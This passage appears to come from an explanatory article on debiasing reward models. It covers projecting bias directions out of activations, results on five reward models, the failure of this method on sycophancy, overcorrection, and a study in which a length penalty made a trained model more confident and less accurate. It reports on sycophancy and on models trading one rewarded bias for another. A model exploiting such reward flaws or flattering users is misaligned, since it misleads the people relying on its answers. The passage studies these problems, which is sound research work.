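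p = (average of h⁺ − average of h⁻) / length of that difference.

They then subtract the part of each activation that lies along p:

new h = h − α × (p·h) × p.

Nearly all the experiments used α = 1, which removes the entire component along p. The method needs hundreds of labelled examples for each bias but no retraining.

Suppose activations have only two entries, and average (4, 5) for verbose solutions and (1, 1) for concise ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). For an activation h = (5, 5), p·h is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7p = (4.2, 5.6) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). The table applies this to three invented responses and two reward models. Model A's score is 2 × first entry − second entry, and model B's is first entry − 2 × second entry.

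| Response | Activation | After projection | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, verbose | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) | 5 → 2.2 | −5 → 2.0 |
| Correct, concise | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) | 3 → 2.2 | 0 → 2.0 |
| Wrong, concise | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 → −0.9 | −3 → −0.8 |

Model A rewards verbosity, while model B penalises it so strongly that a wrong concise answer scores higher than a correct verbose one. The same projection corrects both models. With a linear scoring layer of weights w, it changes the score by −(w·p) × (p·h). Because w·p is 0.4 for model A and −1.0 for model B, the projection lowers the scores of verbose answers relative to concise ones in model A and raises them in model B. Correct answers still score higher than the wrong one after the projection, because they also differ from it in a direction that the projection doesn't change. In a real model,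 the verbose and concise versions of an answer do not differ exactly along p, so a correction usually leaves some of the bias.

### Results by backbone

The next table gives results for the five reward models whose biases Fein and colleagues had measured. The length column is accuracy with verbose correct solutions minus accuracy with concise ones. The hedging column is the accuracy lost when only the correct answer is hedged. The position column is the standard deviation of accuracy across positions A to D. The last column is accuracy on RewardBench 2 with all corrections applied at once.

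| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Position | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 22.3 → 6.4 | 26.4 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 9.8 → 9.5 | 69.8 → 68.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 5.4 → 4.4 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 4.5 → 4.6 | 89.4 → 88.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 8.3 → 6.9 | 79.8 → 77.9 |

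The projection nearly eliminated the loss from hedging in all five models. It removed almost all of DeBERTa's length bias and about three quarters of the opposite bias in three newer models. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it removed only a quarter, and the change was not significant. Position bias fell by 71% in DeBERTa and by less than 20% in every newer model.

The gains from debiasing did not consistently rise or fall with backbone strength. Models gained more where their bias was larger, so the newer models benefited more from the correction for hedging, and DeBERTa benefited more from those for length and position. Debiasing removed almost the same share of length bias (75% and 78%) from the two Qwen models, which differ mainly in size.

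The correction for hedging weakened the four newer models' preference for the direct version of a correct answer, but made it depend more on whether the model had ranked that answer first. Before the correction, the models preferred the direct version 95% to 99% of the time when they had ranked the answer first, and 74% to 94% of the time when they had not. After the correction, they preferred it 63% to 72% of the time when they had ranked the answer first, and 33% to 48% of the time when they had not.

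Overall accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues tested statistically whether each model stayed within 5 points of its original score, and all of them passed. But roughly 5 points separate first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a model could pass this test and still lose enough accuracy to matter to a developer choosing among the top models.

A further experiment is closer to how developers use reward models. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 grade-school maths questions, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of DeBERTa's picks from 32.8% to 36.4%, or about 29 more questions, but changed the accuracy of the four newer models by at most 0.2 points in either direction. Among solutions to the same question, DeBERTa's rewards had a correlation of 0.30 with length, while those of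 the newer models were all within 0.03 of zero, so the newer models had almost no length bias to remove. This result is the clearest parallel to HANS, although DeBERTa's larger bias may come from its older preference data rather than its backbone.

### Sycophancy and style

The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues computed a direction from answers that agree or disagree with a user's suggestion, then projected that direction out. The rates below are unweighted averages over four question sets. The second column covers questions the reward model had got right without a suggestion, and the third covers questions it had got wrong.

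| Reward model | Switches to a wrong suggestion | Accepts a suggestion that corrects its error |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |

Every model lost more agreement with correct suggestions than with wrong ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 54 points of agreement with correct suggestions and 2 points with wrong ones. A correction that suppresses agreement in general cannot help much, because agreeing is right when the user is right. An effective correction would need a direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of agreement, and the activations hardly contain one. A linear classifier trained to tell them apart reached an AUC of 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5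 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for length.

Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant to linear correction, but their evidence for this is weaker. A linear classifier could detect style in all five models, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered this to about 0.53 in four of them. By that measure, style looks more like length than like sycophancy. A better reason for caution is that style is tied to content, so removing it could also remove information about quality.

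### Overcorrection

The four newer reward models already penalised verbose maths solutions, so a correction designed for an older model's bias towards length could make the newer models worse.

Fein and colleagues compared their projection with an existing length correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On open-ended prompts, the correction did what it was designed to do, reducing the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. The results were different for the correlation within a single prompt, which is what matters to a developer choosing among answers to that prompt.

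| Reward model | Open-ended prompts, correlation | Maths, correlation | Maths, accuracy of the picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.02 | 32.8 → 32.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 65.8 → 66.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → 0.13 | 71.9 → 71.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 68.3 → 68.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 71.5 → 67.9 |

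Debiasing reduced DeBERTa's length bias on both open-ended and maths prompts. On open-ended prompts, three of the four newer models went from slightly preferring longer answers to preferring shorter ones, and the fourth's existing preference for shorter answers grew stronger. On maths prompts, length bias increased in all four. AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks became 3.6 points less accurate.

The trend between answer length and reward across prompts is probably a poor measure of length bias, because some questions need longer answers that also deserve higher rewards. Subtracting this trend penalises a long answer relative to a short one even when both answer the same question.

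The projection can also overcorrect. Fein and colleagues used it to try to make reward models prefer confident statements only when the answer was correct. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The two Llama models had been the best calibrated, so the direction it removed probably encoded useful information about confidence as well as a bias. With α = 0.5, neither model's correlation fell.

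A developer can find the sign and size of a bias before treating it. For length, this takes a set of questions with two correct answers each, one concise and one verbose. Subtracting the concise answer's reward from the verbose one's gives a difference for each question. With n questions, an average difference d and a standard deviation s, the 95% interval is roughly

d ± 2 × s / √n.

The following numbers are invented. Both reward models score 100 such pairs, the standard deviation is 2, and the verbose answers are 300 words longer.

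| | Older reward model | Newer reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, verbose − concise | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| 95% interval | +1.1 to +1.9 | −1.0 to −0.2 |
| Difference after a penalty of 0.5 per 100 words | 0.0 | −2.1 |

The penalty is exactly right for the older model but more than triples the newer model's bias. To judge whether a bias matters, the developer can compare it with the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers. If that gap is 3 points, the newer model's bias is 20% of the gap before the penalty and 70% after it. After the penalty, many wrong concise answers would score higher than correct verbose ones.

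Where no answer is objectively correct, a reward model's bias has to be measured against people's choices. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the longer version of an answer 33.7% of the time and the reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time, so a correction that aimed for 50% would have stopped too early. The test pairs also need to resemble the text the reward model will judge. For example, the Skywork models' length bias runs in opposite directions on maths and on open-ended instructions, so the same correction cannot be right for both.

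### When removing one bias strengthens another

Even a correction with the right sign can have side effects once a language model trains on the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a length penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100.

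They ran the training with four random seeds for each of three values of λ. These are the averages without a penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well this confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

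The penalty shortened responses, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. With the penalty, multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models already score low. Accuracy may also have dropped because shorter responses left out reasoning that the model needed.

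The experiment covers one language model and one reward model. The researchers set the penalty by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. Skywork-Llama-8B favours longer answers only slightly, so a penalty fitted to the measured bias might do less damage.

Tests on a fixed set of responses cannot detect this failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can give identical results for a correction that works, one that shifts the bias to another feature, and one that lowers quality, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. Their proof keeps the corrected reward model and the test the same and varies only the language model that trains on the reward. The outcome depends on what that model learns to write, which the fixed set does not contain.

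They then examined 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to show that its method had succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the researchers' own re-tests. Another 12 reported better quality in text that a language model produced under the corrected reward, but did not track whether other biases had grown. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of such text.

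The evidence for the 30 methods also fits less favourable outcomes, though this does not mean the methods failed. One of the 30 is the projection by Fein and colleagues, and Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers. When reward models chose among 64 open-ended answers, the answers chosen with a length correction beat those chosen without it for four of the five models, but won only 46% of comparisons for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Lamparth and colleagues recommend certifying a method by testing it with at least two different language models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality.

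### Values inherited from the backbone

None of the experiments above tested a method on inherited values, such as the tendency of Llama-based reward models to rank words like "freedom" higher than Gemma-based ones do. Both main approaches could in principle be used. Fein and colleagues' method needs only two contrasting sets of answers, so a researcher could compute a direction from answers about personal goals and answers about relationships. But projecting it out would remove any reward difference between the two kinds of answer, and nobody has measured whether people prefer one. The direction might also carry useful information, as the confidence direction did, because an answer about job interviews should mention skills.

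Added comparisons could supply evidence that ordinary preference data lack. About 100,000 general comparisons largely closed the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Bharadwaj and colleagues used far fewer to change the preference for jargon, with 750 targeted examples and 250 ordinary ones. A similar number might be enough to change a value inherited from the pretrained model, but someone would first have to decide which answer the reward model should prefer.
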